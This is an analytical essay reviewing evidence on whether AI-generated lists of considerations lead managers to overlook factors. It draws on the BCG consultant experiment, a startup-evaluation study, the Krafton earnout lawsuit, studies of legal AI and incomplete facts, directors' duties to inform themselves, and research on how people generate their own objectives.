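Reviewers seem to catch more omissions when they have something to compare the AI's output with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that AI reviewers of medical notes are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts, as Chen and colleagues had found with answer keys. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. The AI reviewers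 improved when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note, although the better of two versions still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. This method works only when the transcript contains the missing fact.

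## Has the effect been shown in managers?

A brief search found no experiment that tested the effect directly by giving managers, executives or MBA students an AI list of considerations and then measuring how complete they believed it to be, whether they kept looking, or which factors they missed. The existing experiments with managers and consultants mostly measure something else, such as accuracy or optimism, so they are indirect evidence. Their results are also mixed, since in one of them AI led people to consider a much wider range of factors.

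### A clue in the interview notes

The closest result on omitted factors comes from management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did realistic work with or without GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. This boundary is hard to predict because tasks on either side can look equally difficult.

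About half of the consultants worked on a case about Kleding, an invented company with one brand each for men, women and children. They had to tell the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had up to an hour, a spreadsheet of each brand's results and notes from interviews with company insiders.

The case had one right answer. To reach it, consultants had to reconcile the spreadsheet with subtle clues in the interview notes, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). GPT-4 handled the surface-level figures correctly but missed a critical insight in the interviews, and consultants who used it tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. The share of consultants who answered correctly was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 plus a short course on how to use it.

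Published summaries put this drop at either 19% or 23%, and both seem to be correct. The two AI groups averaged about 65.3%, which is 19 percentage points below 84.5%, or 23% lower in relative terms.

The consultants were in much the same position as the manager in the layoff case. The AI's answer left out the decisive information, which was in their own files and which most of their colleagues found without AI. Skill didn't protect them either. In its own account, BCG reports that even the consultants who had done best on a similar case without AI performed 17% worse when they had GPT-4.

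But the experiment doesn't isolate omission errors. Graders marked each recommendation as right or wrong, so a consultant who overlooked the clue got the same mark as one who noticed it but trusted GPT-4's reasoning anyway. Many participants told BCG they found that reasoning very convincing. GPT-4 could also give them a specific wrong answer, and adopting it would be a commission error, whereas a list of things to consider usually leaves the choice to the manager.

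BCG also designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. The result shows what can happen when the AI misses something, but not how often that happens. Suppose consultants with GPT-4 are right 95% (an invented figure) of the time when its first answer is correct and 70.6% of the time when it is wrong. If unaided consultants are right 84.5% of the time on both kinds of case, those with GPT-4 do better overall if its first answer is correct in more than about 57% of cases.

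### A warning that didn't help

The short course lasted about 30 minutes. BCG told participants about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems, showed them an example of it failing at reasoning and warned them not to rely on it heavily. They still did about ten points worse than consultants who had GPT-4 but no training. BCG wonders whether the course made them overconfident in their ability to use the tool.

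This fits the flight experiment, in which warnings did little to help students notice events the aid had failed to announce. A general warning that GPT-4 can be wrong doesn't include an instruction to go back to the interview notes. Instructing consultants to read the notes before opening GPT-4 might have worked better, but the experiment with consultants didn't test that.

Low motivation is an unlikely explanation, since BCG recorded participation in performance reviews and counted it towards annual bonuses. However, the participants were junior, with up to four years of work experience on average, and they were advising an imaginary chief executive instead of making a decision whose consequences they would face themselves.

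The other big limitation is the model's age, since a current model might well find the clue at the first attempt. There seems to be no published replication with newer models, so nobody knows whether the gap would shrink, disappear or move to harder cases. BCG noted at the time that participants could get the right answer even from GPT-4 by prompting it to work through the problem more carefully.

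### Better work, but more alike

The other consultants had to develop a new shoe for an underserved market. With AI, they completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher in quality. One task was to write "a list of steps needed to launch the product" that was "concise but comprehensive". Managers ask chatbots for similar lists, but the graders scored answers for creativity, persuasiveness, analysis and writing. They had no reference list of launch steps, so a high score doesn't mean that a list was complete.

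BCG also found that the ideas of consultants who used GPT-4 were 41% less diverse as a group. This could matter for omissions, because managers often rely on colleagues to think of what they have missed. As a hypothetical example, two managers who each independently think of half the material factors would cover 75% between them. If they both bring the same AI list with 70% coverage, each covers more than before, but together they cover only 70%. The diversity figure comes from product ideas, though, and even without AI, people may vary less in the risks they think of.

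### When AI widened the list

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, published in *Strategy Science*, provides the strongest evidence in AI's favour. It is also the only one of these experiments that measured how many kinds of consideration people wrote down. The 348 participants, recruited online, all said they had held a job with responsibility for business strategy, and about 70% described themselves as managers or top-level employees.

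Each participant watched pitch videos for two startups from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, listed the pros and cons of each as an investor might, and predicted which would be more successful. One startup sold a water-filter bottle and had raised its money, delivered on time and gone on sale elsewhere. The other sold a charging and storage product for power sockets and had done none of these things. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and limited some to three minutes per startup.

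They then sorted everyone's points into ten categories, such as costs, market size and how easily a rival could copy the product. With ten categories for each of two startups, the highest possible score was 20. The "non-consumer points" in the table concern industry structure, imitation, costs, operations, the business model or funding. People tend to overlook these when they judge a product as a customer would.

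| Measure | No AI, no time limit | AI, no time limit | No AI, three minutes | AI, three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered, out of 20 | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
| Points per category | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Non-consumer points | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
| Chose the successful startup | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

Without a time limit, people with the chatbot covered more than twice as many categories as people without it. This result is evidence against the claim that AI lists generally narrow managers' thinking, and it is consistent with the net benefit of AI plans in the event-planning experiment.

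However, part of the gain came from the study's design. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to organise its pros and cons by the same criteria they used for scoring, so every participant with AI had a structured prompt written by strategy experts, which a manager typing an ordinary question would not have. To keep the chatbot from inventing facts, the researchers also told it to use only information from the videos. This made it unlikely to mention weaknesses the founders had kept quiet about, which a real investor would want to know.

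Even with this help, people's lists covered fewer than half of the 20 categories on average. Some categories may have had nothing relevant in the videos. People may also have stopped once their lists looked long enough. They sent an average of 3.83 messages across the two startups, or fewer than two for each. But the study didn't measure when or why they stopped, and nobody asked them how complete they thought the chatbot's answers were.

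The researchers also did not remove anything from the chatbot's answers, whereas Colombatto and colleagues removed material from their event plans. The study therefore measures the chatbot's net effect but not the effect of what its answers left out.

The time limit removed most of the benefit. The chatbot added 5.3 categories when people had unlimited time, but only 0.9 when they had three minutes, including the time to watch the video. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that people with the time limit wrote slightly fewer points with the chatbot than without it, though spread over more categories. They had the chatbot's output to read as well, but no extra time. A manager who turns to AI because of a deadline may therefore gain much less from it than one with more time.

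### Why longer lists didn't clearly improve the choice

People with AI chose the successful startup slightly more often, both with and without a time limit, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study was too small to settle the question. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the effect between 11 percentage points worse and 18 points better without a time limit, and between 4 points worse and 25 points better with one. Everyone also judged the same two startups, so one misleading detail in one video could have affected the whole result.

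The researchers offer some reasons why considering more points might not help. People with the chatbot reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists, and later remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. They were also less likely to remember the AI's points than their own.

This is awkward for the coverage formula used earlier, which counts a factor as considered once it is on the list. A manager may see notice law as item 14 of 20 and give it no thought when deciding. The list's coverage then overstates how much the manager considered, and a longer list could widen the gap.

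In the startup study, people with AI wrote lists that were less like the average participant's, whereas BCG found that AI made ideas more alike. The different measures may explain much of this apparent conflict. Lists that covered more categories were nearly always further from the average in the startup study, so AI could have moved lists away from it simply by making them broader. Two lists could also both be far from the average and still be very similar to each other.

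### Executives and the price of Nvidia shares

An experiment published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025 compared consulting AI with asking colleagues. Çelebi (2025) describes it in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. About 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups. One discussed the forecast with peers, and the other consulted ChatGPT and was not allowed to talk to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

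The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than its first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give prices with decimals, and the discussion group less likely. The researchers took the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

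Çelebi lists several possible reasons, including an "illusion of knowledge" from having such a capable tool. This sounds like the illusion of completeness, which the experiment didn't test for. Participants each answered with a single number, so there was no list to misjudge and no record of which factors they considered. An executive could become more optimistic after forgetting about competition from other chipmakers, or after weighing it carefully and deciding it didn't matter.

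ChatGPT may have given bad advice. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that when language models forecast returns on individual shares, they extrapolate too much from recent trends. Their forecasts are too optimistic, and the ranges they give are too narrow. Nvidia's price had been rising steeply, so executives who adopted ChatGPT's forecast would have become more optimistic even if they had considered every relevant factor. They may also have copied their decimals from ChatGPT, in which case the decimals are weak evidence of how confident they were.

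The comparison is also weak because the two groups differed in whether they had other people to talk to, as well as in whether they used ChatGPT. A third group that made its second forecast alone, without any advice, would have shown how much people change their forecasts anyway. The experiment also covered only one share and used a version of ChatGPT without live market data, and the optimistic group's forecasts would have looked sound if the price had risen further.

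Still, the discussion group's improvement is mildly encouraging for a manager thinking of asking a colleague. Other people can supply facts the AI doesn't have. Even without such facts, they can improve a forecast, because high and low guesses partly cancel out when people move their guesses towards each other's. Çelebi suggests getting a first assessment from the AI and then having the team debate, but no group in the experiment did both.

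### Reading a brief that AI helped to write

Managers often receive AI output second-hand, in a document from someone on their team. Yang, Allen and colleagues studied this in *GPT in the Loop*, using a June 2023 experiment with mid-level managers at a large consulting firm. Two master's students wrote research briefs for four invented client requests, then revised each with ChatGPT 3.5. Each manager rated both versions of two briefs. Only 27 of the 45 managers who attended completed the experiment.

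The researchers told 16 of these managers which version had involved ChatGPT. The other 11 couldn't tell. They thought ChatGPT had contributed to 77% of both the revised briefs and the originals, which works out to 17 out of 22 in each case. Managers can't take extra care with AI-assisted work if they don't know which work it is. However, the two versions had much in common, since one was a revision of the other.

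Knowing how the briefs were made led managers to say they would put more of the content into a client proposal. The increase was about 13 percentage points for the original briefs and similar for the revised ones. Because there were so few managers and so many dropped out, this result may not apply elsewhere.

On average, the managers would have used about 56% of a brief's content, so they didn't accept everything they read. But this figure covers only content already in the brief. Finding out whether they noticed omissions would require a different question, such as what they would add. Yang and colleagues asked how engaging each brief was, how likely a partner or client was to accept it and how long it must have taken to write. A brief that left out a serious risk could score well on all of these.

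### Options that managers stop proposing

In *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Humberd and Geleilate argue that an AI system could also affect which kinds of solution managers think of, and warn of a "control trap". They cite a study in which managers worked on a problem about employees' behaviour and working conditions. Those who used ChatGPT were more likely to propose solutions based on control than solutions centred on people. Humberd and Geleilate attribute this to AI systems' emphasis on efficiency, predictability and data.

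If they are right, an AI list for the layoff might cover selection criteria and handovers thoroughly but include little about shorter hours, retraining or asking for volunteers. A manager who knew about this tendency might be able to predict the gap and ask for the missing kind of option by name.

But managers who propose a control-based solution may have considered the alternatives and decided that they wouldn't work. The explanation is also open to question, because managers choose how to describe the problem to ChatGPT. A manager who complains about employees' behaviour may get advice on controlling it, and a different description of the same workplace might produce different advice.

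### The evidence in one table

None of these studies measured perceived completeness or counted what managers missed because an AI list left it out. The case of the missed clue comes closest to doing so. The startup study gives the best reason to expect that AI can broaden what managers consider.

| Study | Participants | Task | Measured | Bearing on omitted factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants, about half on the case with a hidden clue | Choose a brand to invest in | Whether the choice was right | Fairly close: GPT-4 missed a clue that most people found unaided, but it may also have recommended the wrong brand |
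| *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* | 348 people with strategy experience | List pros and cons of two startups and pick one | Categories covered and accuracy of the pick | Points the other way: much wider lists with AI, though the chatbot used the scoring categories |
| *Harvard Business Review* experiment, as described by Çelebi | About 300 managers and executives | Forecast a share price | Optimism, accuracy and use of decimals | Weak: no list and no record of factors considered |
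| Yang and colleagues | 27 managers at a consulting firm | Rate briefs written with and without ChatGPT | Ratings and willingness to use the content | Weak: nobody asked what was missing |
| Humberd and Geleilate, in MIT Sloan Management Review | Managers | Solve a problem about employees | Type of solution proposed | Suggestive: some kinds of option may drop out |

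## What happens when the missing factor is a legal one?

A manager can rarely find out what a list left out, but a lawsuit sometimes reveals it, because a judge compares the decision with a contract or a statute. Legal duties are also easy to leave off a general list, because whether a duty applies can depend on the jurisdiction, the number of people affected, dates, the wording of a contract and what the company has already done. A manager who doesn't know that such a fact matters has no reason to put it in the prompt.

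### How a general entry hides a specific duty

Suppose that a manager asks an AI system what to consider before firing an executive whose contract allows dismissal only for cause. Either of these invented entries might appear on the list:

- Ensure that the dismissal complies with the contract and applicable law.
- Put every ground you know of in the termination letter. In a Delaware contract dispute, you may not be able to rely later on one that you knew about and left out.

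The first entry applies to almost any dismissal anywhere, and the manager might tick it off after checking the notice period. It also makes the second entry look unnecessary, since "applicable law" includes any rule about termination letters. Russo and Kolzow tested this ambiguity with fault trees.

The second entry is easy to act on, but only for someone who sees it before the letter goes out, and it is useless to a company whose contract falls under different law. An AI system that has no information about where the company is or what the contract says could list the rule only alongside a great many others that might apply, so the general entry is the natural one to write.

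### The chief executive who asked ChatGPT

In 2021, the South Korean video game company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that made the underwater game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough revenue, an arrangement called an earnout. The contract left the studio's two founders and Ted Gill, who ran its business side, in control as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could fire them only for cause.

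In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful release of *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, felt the company had overpaid and consulted ChatGPT about how to avoid the earnout. Krafton followed most of the resulting plan, and on July 1 it sent all three executives termination letters. The sellers' representative sued, and Vice Chancellor Will ruled in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026) that Krafton had broken the contract.

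According to the opinion, Kim heard about the legal risk from a colleague and then from ChatGPT. On June 2, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that the company would probably still owe the earnout if it fired the three for cause, and that doing so could expose it to "lawsuit and reputation risk". ChatGPT then told him that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. When he complained to Park about this answer, she sent him the clause that gave the executives control of the studio.

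Kim therefore knew about the legal risk a month before the firings. He overrode a warning, which is different from an omission error.

The plan that ChatGPT wrote next is harder to classify. The legal entries Will quotes are general, such as preparing memos on interpreting the contract, logging all communications and seeking outside advice. None of them mentions that the contract left launch decisions to the studio's executives or that it defined "cause" narrowly. The plan also recommended locking down the publishing rights on Steam, the online store where the studio sold its games. Krafton did so, which took away a power the contract had given the executives. Following that advice was closer to a commission error. But Will quotes only part of the plan, and Kim already had the clause about control, so even if the plan left it out, that can't explain why he went ahead.

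In *Attorney ChatGPT*, the Polish lawyer Nogacki argues that the plan had the headings and steps of a strategy for a typical earnout dispute, but that ChatGPT had not read this contract. The opinion doesn't establish that ChatGPT hadn't read it. Kim deleted the chat about cancelling the earnout, so we don't know what he told ChatGPT or what else the answer contained. Nogacki also suggests that ChatGPT gave way because Kim was frustrated with its first answer, but the complaints Will quotes were in messages to Park. His more general point is still good, since the plan's quoted entries would fit almost any dispute of this kind and could easily make an executive feel that the strategy was complete.

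The following facts helped to decide the case, and a general question about firing executives would probably contain none of them.

| Type of fact | What it was in this case | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction and contract | Employment agreements under California law made the three "at will" employees, but the purchase agreement, under Delaware law, protected them | Someone who read only the employment agreements might think that Krafton was free to fire them |
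| Definition | The relevant part of "cause" was an intentional act of dishonesty | The three had wrongly downloaded company data, but to protect it and not to deceive Krafton |
| Past conduct | Krafton had known about and accepted the founders' reduced roles | It couldn't claim that they had hidden the change |
| Timing | Krafton knew about the reduced roles before July 1 but left them out of the termination letters | It couldn't use them as a new justification in court |
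| Number of people | The right to control lasted while any one of the three remained | Reinstating Gill alone was enough to restore it |

The fourth row is the rule about termination letters from the two entries above. Krafton's letters gave only one reason, that the executives intended to release the game too early, and the company dropped that reason during the lawsuit. Will would have rejected the argument about reduced roles anyway, because the founders hadn't been dishonest about them.

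A lack of lawyers doesn't explain the outcome either, because Kim had brought in Krafton's legal department by the end of May, and it wrote one of the letters that resulted from the plan. Will's ruling reinstated Gill and extended the earnout deadline by the 258 days since his termination. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that the two sides later settled and Gill stepped down again.

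### What non-lawyers leave out

Kim had a colleague who could send him the right clause. Many people who ask an AI system about a legal problem have to decide for themselves which facts to mention, and a small experiment suggests that they leave out a lot.

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, two minutes to read the facts of a real civil case. The students then had to describe the case from memory to a legal assistant and ask whether the plaintiff would win. Legal experts had marked the details relevant to the central points of dispute. The law students included 86.6% of these details. The other students' descriptions were nearly as long but included 68.1%, so they left out more than twice as many key details.

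These percentages are rough because each group had only eight people. The students were also recalling a stranger's case after a brief look, whereas real clients know their own affairs and can check their papers. But the students had just read a summary organised by a court, while a manager has to pick out the relevant facts from years of emails, contracts and meetings.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how three language models responded when key details were missing. The models explicitly told the user that information was missing in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. In 34.4% to 41.3% of cases they went straight to predicting the verdict, and in 19.7% to 32.0% they gave general advice without discussing how the missing details might affect it. A manager who receives such advice has little reason to suspect that the prompt left out key details.

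Instructing a model to ask questions helps, but not enough. In the main test, ten models had to ask for missing details in 432 Chinese cases. Claude Opus 5 did best, but in about a quarter of cases neither of the two questions it could ask was both relevant and answerable from the facts. Even after asking questions, the models predicted the verdict about 24% worse on average, in relative terms, than when they had the full facts from the start. A separate AI model played the clients and another judged the questions, so these results don't show how real people would respond.

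Queries from real users suggest the same thing. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analysed what people typed into an AI tool from Frank Bold, an organisation that runs a legal clinic. Nearly 30% of the queries contained facts about the user's situation, while more than 35% sought what amounts to legal advice. Even if every query with facts was a request for advice, at least one in seven requests for advice contained no facts. Some users who included facts gave far more detail than a human lawyer would have needed. Apparently, people can give too much detail and still not know which details matter.

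Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that most tests of legal AI overlook this problem because a lawyer has already selected and organised the facts in them. They cite a mock online court experiment in which trained lawyers and lay people drafted claims from the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting legally relevant details. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions. Lou and Shin worry that better legal reasoning in AI will mainly help people who already have lawyers to prepare the facts.

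An AI given the facts may still not draw the right conclusion from them. In one simulated consultation in *DLawBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the facts and wrote a memo that stuck closely to what the client had said. The memo offered a plausible strategy but didn't identify why the claim would probably fail. The researchers picked this case to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

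The people in these studies also knew they were dealing with a legal problem. A manager who asks an AI system what to consider before a reorganisation may not realise that the problem is a legal one, as with the layoff in May, and would then have even less reason to mention the facts a lawyer would ask about.

### Who bears the consequences

The company usually pays first. Krafton was the defendant, not Kim or the maker of ChatGPT, and the sellers didn't need to show that anybody had been careless. A company that breaks a contract is generally liable even if none of its managers realised the clause applied, so "the AI didn't mention it" is rarely a defence. Employees, customers or business partners may also suffer losses they never recover.

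Directors have a separate duty to the company to inform themselves before they decide. The leading American case is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent in how they approved its sale. They had met for about two hours, heard a 20-minute presentation from the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and approved the deal without reading the merger agreement. The court held that directors must consider all material information reasonably available to them. A contract in the company's files is reasonably available even if an AI-generated list omits it.

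Few directors pay damages for this kind of failure. Delaware changed its law in 1986 to let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and many companies have done so. Their shareholders then bear most of the loss.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, reports from its officers and employees, or advice from outside experts. For an outside expert, the directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care.

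Lawyers disagree about how AI fits in. An article on Mondaq argues that AI can't qualify by itself because the law assumes human expertise and accountability, so directors must rely on the people who use and check the AI's output. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) is somewhat more permissive about AI systems that monitor a company for its board. It argues that such a system doesn't have to be flawless and directors don't have to understand its inner workings, but they must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

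*Van Gorkom* offers some support for the stricter view. The court refused to treat the chief executive's presentation as a report the directors could rely on, partly because he was largely uninformed about the agreement he was describing. An AI system that has never received the contract is in a similar position, however well it writes about contracts in general.

Having an employee check the AI's list may protect the directors more than it improves the list. The board can then say that it relied on an employee's report, even if the employee checked only the entries already on the list.

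Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in May 2026, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that a board had failed to oversee AI risks. The Krafton ruling doesn't show how a court would decide one, because it concerned a breach of contract, not the duties of Krafton's directors.

Australian law is more explicit about what directors must do with advice. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act, a court presumes that a director's reliance on an employee or professional adviser was reasonable only if the director acted in good faith and made an independent assessment of the advice. *ASIC v Healey* (2011), a case about the Centro group of shopping-centre companies, shows how demanding Australian courts can be. Centro's directors had approved accounts that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out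 large guarantees the group had given for another company's debts. Management and the auditors had not caught the errors. The Federal Court still found that the directors had breached their duties, because they knew or should have known about the debts and guarantees and should have noticed the problem when they read the accounts.

Centro's directors were much like a manager who knows about an earlier layoff but doesn't notice it is missing from an AI's list. Under the Australian approach, relying on a competent adviser doesn't excuse directors from comparing the advice with what they already know.

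### Why omissions rarely become visible

The Krafton case is weak evidence of how often AI lists leave out legal duties, because lawsuits are more likely to expose a warning that someone ignored than one the AI never gave. An executive who went ahead despite a warning gives the other side excellent evidence, but if the AI never mentioned the risk, the chat contains nothing to quote. The lawyers may not even ask for the chat, since a company that failed to give a required notice is liable whatever its managers had read.

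The chats were relevant in Krafton's case because the company's motives were in dispute, and they helped to show that its stated reasons were a pretext. But Krafton would probably have lost without them, given the wording of the contract and how much the company already knew about the founders' roles. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, nevertheless gives the chats much of the credit for the outcome.

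Many omissions never lead to a lawsuit. The people who lost out may not know they had a right, or the company may settle quietly or find the mistake and correct it. An invented citation is much easier to detect because it appears in a document that the opposing lawyers and the judge will read.

More chats may be disclosed in future. According to Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, executives' conversations with AI tools may not be privileged (protected from disclosure) if they don't involve legal advice from counsel, so the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain them. Kobre & Kim's *Managing AI Governance Risks as U.S. Courts Expand Scrutiny of Corporate Decision-Making* (2026) notes that these conversations are increasingly part of the record in major corporate disputes, although many users still treat them as informal.

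Even a complete record could show only that the AI's list lacked a particular duty and that the manager then overlooked it. To blame the list, somebody would also have to prove the hardest part, that the manager would have thought of the duty, or called a lawyer, without the list. A court sees only what one company did, so it can't make the comparison that an experiment makes by giving some people the list and others nothing.

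## Do checklists, thinking first or a challenge help managers find what is missing?

Researchers have tested several ways of helping people notice what they have left out, including checklists, warnings, enforced delays and critical comments. The best sign that such an aid works is that people find more of the relevant factors. Many experiments instead measure outcomes such as whether people follow wrong advice less often or feel more confident, which can improve without anyone's list becoming more complete.

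### What people leave out of their own lists

Most of these aids rely on people to fill the gaps themselves, so it matters how much they can think of unaided. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured this with business students who were choosing a summer internship or had recently chosen a degree programme. An outsider can't know which objectives matter to a particular student, so the researchers let each student decide:

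1. The students write down every objective that matters to them in the decision.
2. They read a "master list" of about 30 possible objectives and tick the ones that are relevant to them.
3. They match the ticked objectives with their own lists. A ticked objective without a match is one they recognised but hadn't thought of.
4. They rank or rate the ticked objectives by importance.

A student's coverage is the share of ticked objectives that have a match. Judging by the averages, coverage was below half in all three studies.

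| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Only recognised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44% |
| MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 46% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 46% |

The missing objectives mattered to the students. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had listed themselves. Of these students, 35% had not listed the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

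The internship students also had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still missed more than half. The study had no group with less time, so it can't show whether the week helped, but managers can't count on a few days' thought to complete a list.

Students may have ticked too many objectives, because ticking a sensible-looking one is much easier than thinking of it. The researchers partly addressed this by asking the internship students to rate an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9 out of 9, so the students didn't call everything important. But it wasn't on the master list, so the test doesn't show how freely they ticked. Some students also matched objectives generously, which probably caused an error in the other direction by making coverage look higher than it was. One counted "provides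 an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as making good networking contacts.

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists led to worse decisions.

### Twelve executives and 39 objectives

The same paper describes a real case from the mid-1990s, when the disk-drive maker Seagate was combining about a dozen software firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed 12 of its executives, for about an hour each, about what the new business should achieve. He prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, then sent them their lists to correct and extend.

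Together they named 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Each executive had named an average of 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

The paper also gives the number of executives who named each objective, which makes it possible to work out how much a smaller group would have covered. If m of the 12 named an objective, the chance that k executives picked at random would all have missed it is

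C(12 − m, k) / C(12, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Averaged over the 39 objectives, this gives a coverage of 58% for two executives, 72% for three and 90% for six. These figures are somewhat flattering, because the full list contains only what the 12 thought of. But they suggest that a separate list from one well-placed colleague can add a great deal, provided that the colleague writes it without seeing the first one.

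### Categories and examples

In their 2010 experiments, Bond and colleagues looked for ways to improve people's lists. They first asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. Only six of the 84 who answered insisted that their list was complete. However, the students had just seen 36 possible objectives, so their answers don't show how complete they had thought their lists were beforehand.

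Data from the earlier studies also suggested that people think narrowly. In the first MBA study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in the category where they listed the most and 0.58 in the category where they listed the fewest. An even pattern of omissions would have produced averages of 1.84 and 1.36. The evidence for narrow thinking is weaker than these figures suggest, because the researchers identified each student's strongest and weakest categories after seeing the lists, so some of the gap would appear even if omissions were random.

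Category headings should help if narrowness is the problem. In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added 4.5 more. This raised their coverage of the relevant master-list objectives from 9.6 to 12.5 out of 21.9, or from 44% to 57%. Every student got both the headings and a second attempt, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the headings.

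The students in this experiment also rated how complete they believed their final lists to be. Their answers would be useful for studying the illusion of completeness, but the paper doesn't report them.

In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had only one attempt to list objectives for choosing a programme. Each wrote on a page with blank lines, a page with five category headings, or a page that began with four sample objectives.

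| Page | Objectives listed | Relevant objectives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Category headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four sample objectives | 12.2 (10.45 after adjustment) | 10.8 |

The adjustment is necessary because the four sample objectives count towards the total. Students with blank lines thought of 2.24 of the four on their own, on average, so the samples added 1.76 to the other group's total. After subtracting this, that group did not list reliably more objectives than students who had no help.

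The headings made the lists 38% longer, but people still left out just as many relevant objectives. Bond and colleagues suggest that people with headings wrote more specific entries rather than a more complete set. Anyone who judged the lists by length would have wrongly concluded that the headings greatly improved coverage.

Students who saw the sample objectives missed about three more relevant objectives, so the samples seem to have done harm. This fits part-list cueing, although the choice of samples may also have mattered. Three of the four concerned the reputation or ranking of the school and its teachers, which could have drawn attention away from cost, location or family. It's also unclear whether every student matched the four printed samples to the master list. Any student who matched only their own entries would appear to have missed more than they had.

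Applying these results to AI-generated lists, which usually contain both headings and examples, is an inference. A manager could ask the AI for headings only, write their own entries beneath them, and then ask for the items. The experiment suggests that the headings would lengthen the manager's list without necessarily improving its coverage, so the main advantage would be that the manager thinks before reading the items. Reading the items may still help, because although four sample objectives add little by themselves, an AI list of 20 may add more ideas than it keeps the manager from thinking of, as the AI plans did in the event-planning experiment.

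### Telling people that something is missing

The third experiment produced the clearest success. Bond and colleagues had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship, and the students listed an average of 6.39 each. The researchers then used six versions of a request to add to the lists.

The control group only had to review their lists and add anything they had missed. The other five groups first read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can think of more with little extra effort.

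| Request | Average number added | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Four out of five students who were asked only to check for omissions added nothing. The warning alone increased the average number of additions fivefold, so most students must have been able to think of more. Students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), so they probably weren't just filling space. Adding headings to the warning had no reliable further benefit.

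The warning probably worked by lowering perceived completeness, but the experiment doesn't prove this. The warning also encouraged people and told them that the task would be easy, and either message could explain the effect.

People added about 0.3 more objectives for each extra one requested, but those who had to add nine added only about five on average. The experiment counted new entries, not how many more relevant objectives they covered, and the results for category headings had shown that the two can differ. In the dissertation experiment, 4.5 new entries covered 2.9 more relevant objectives. If the same ratio held here, the 2.77 entries people added after the warning would cover about 1.8 more.

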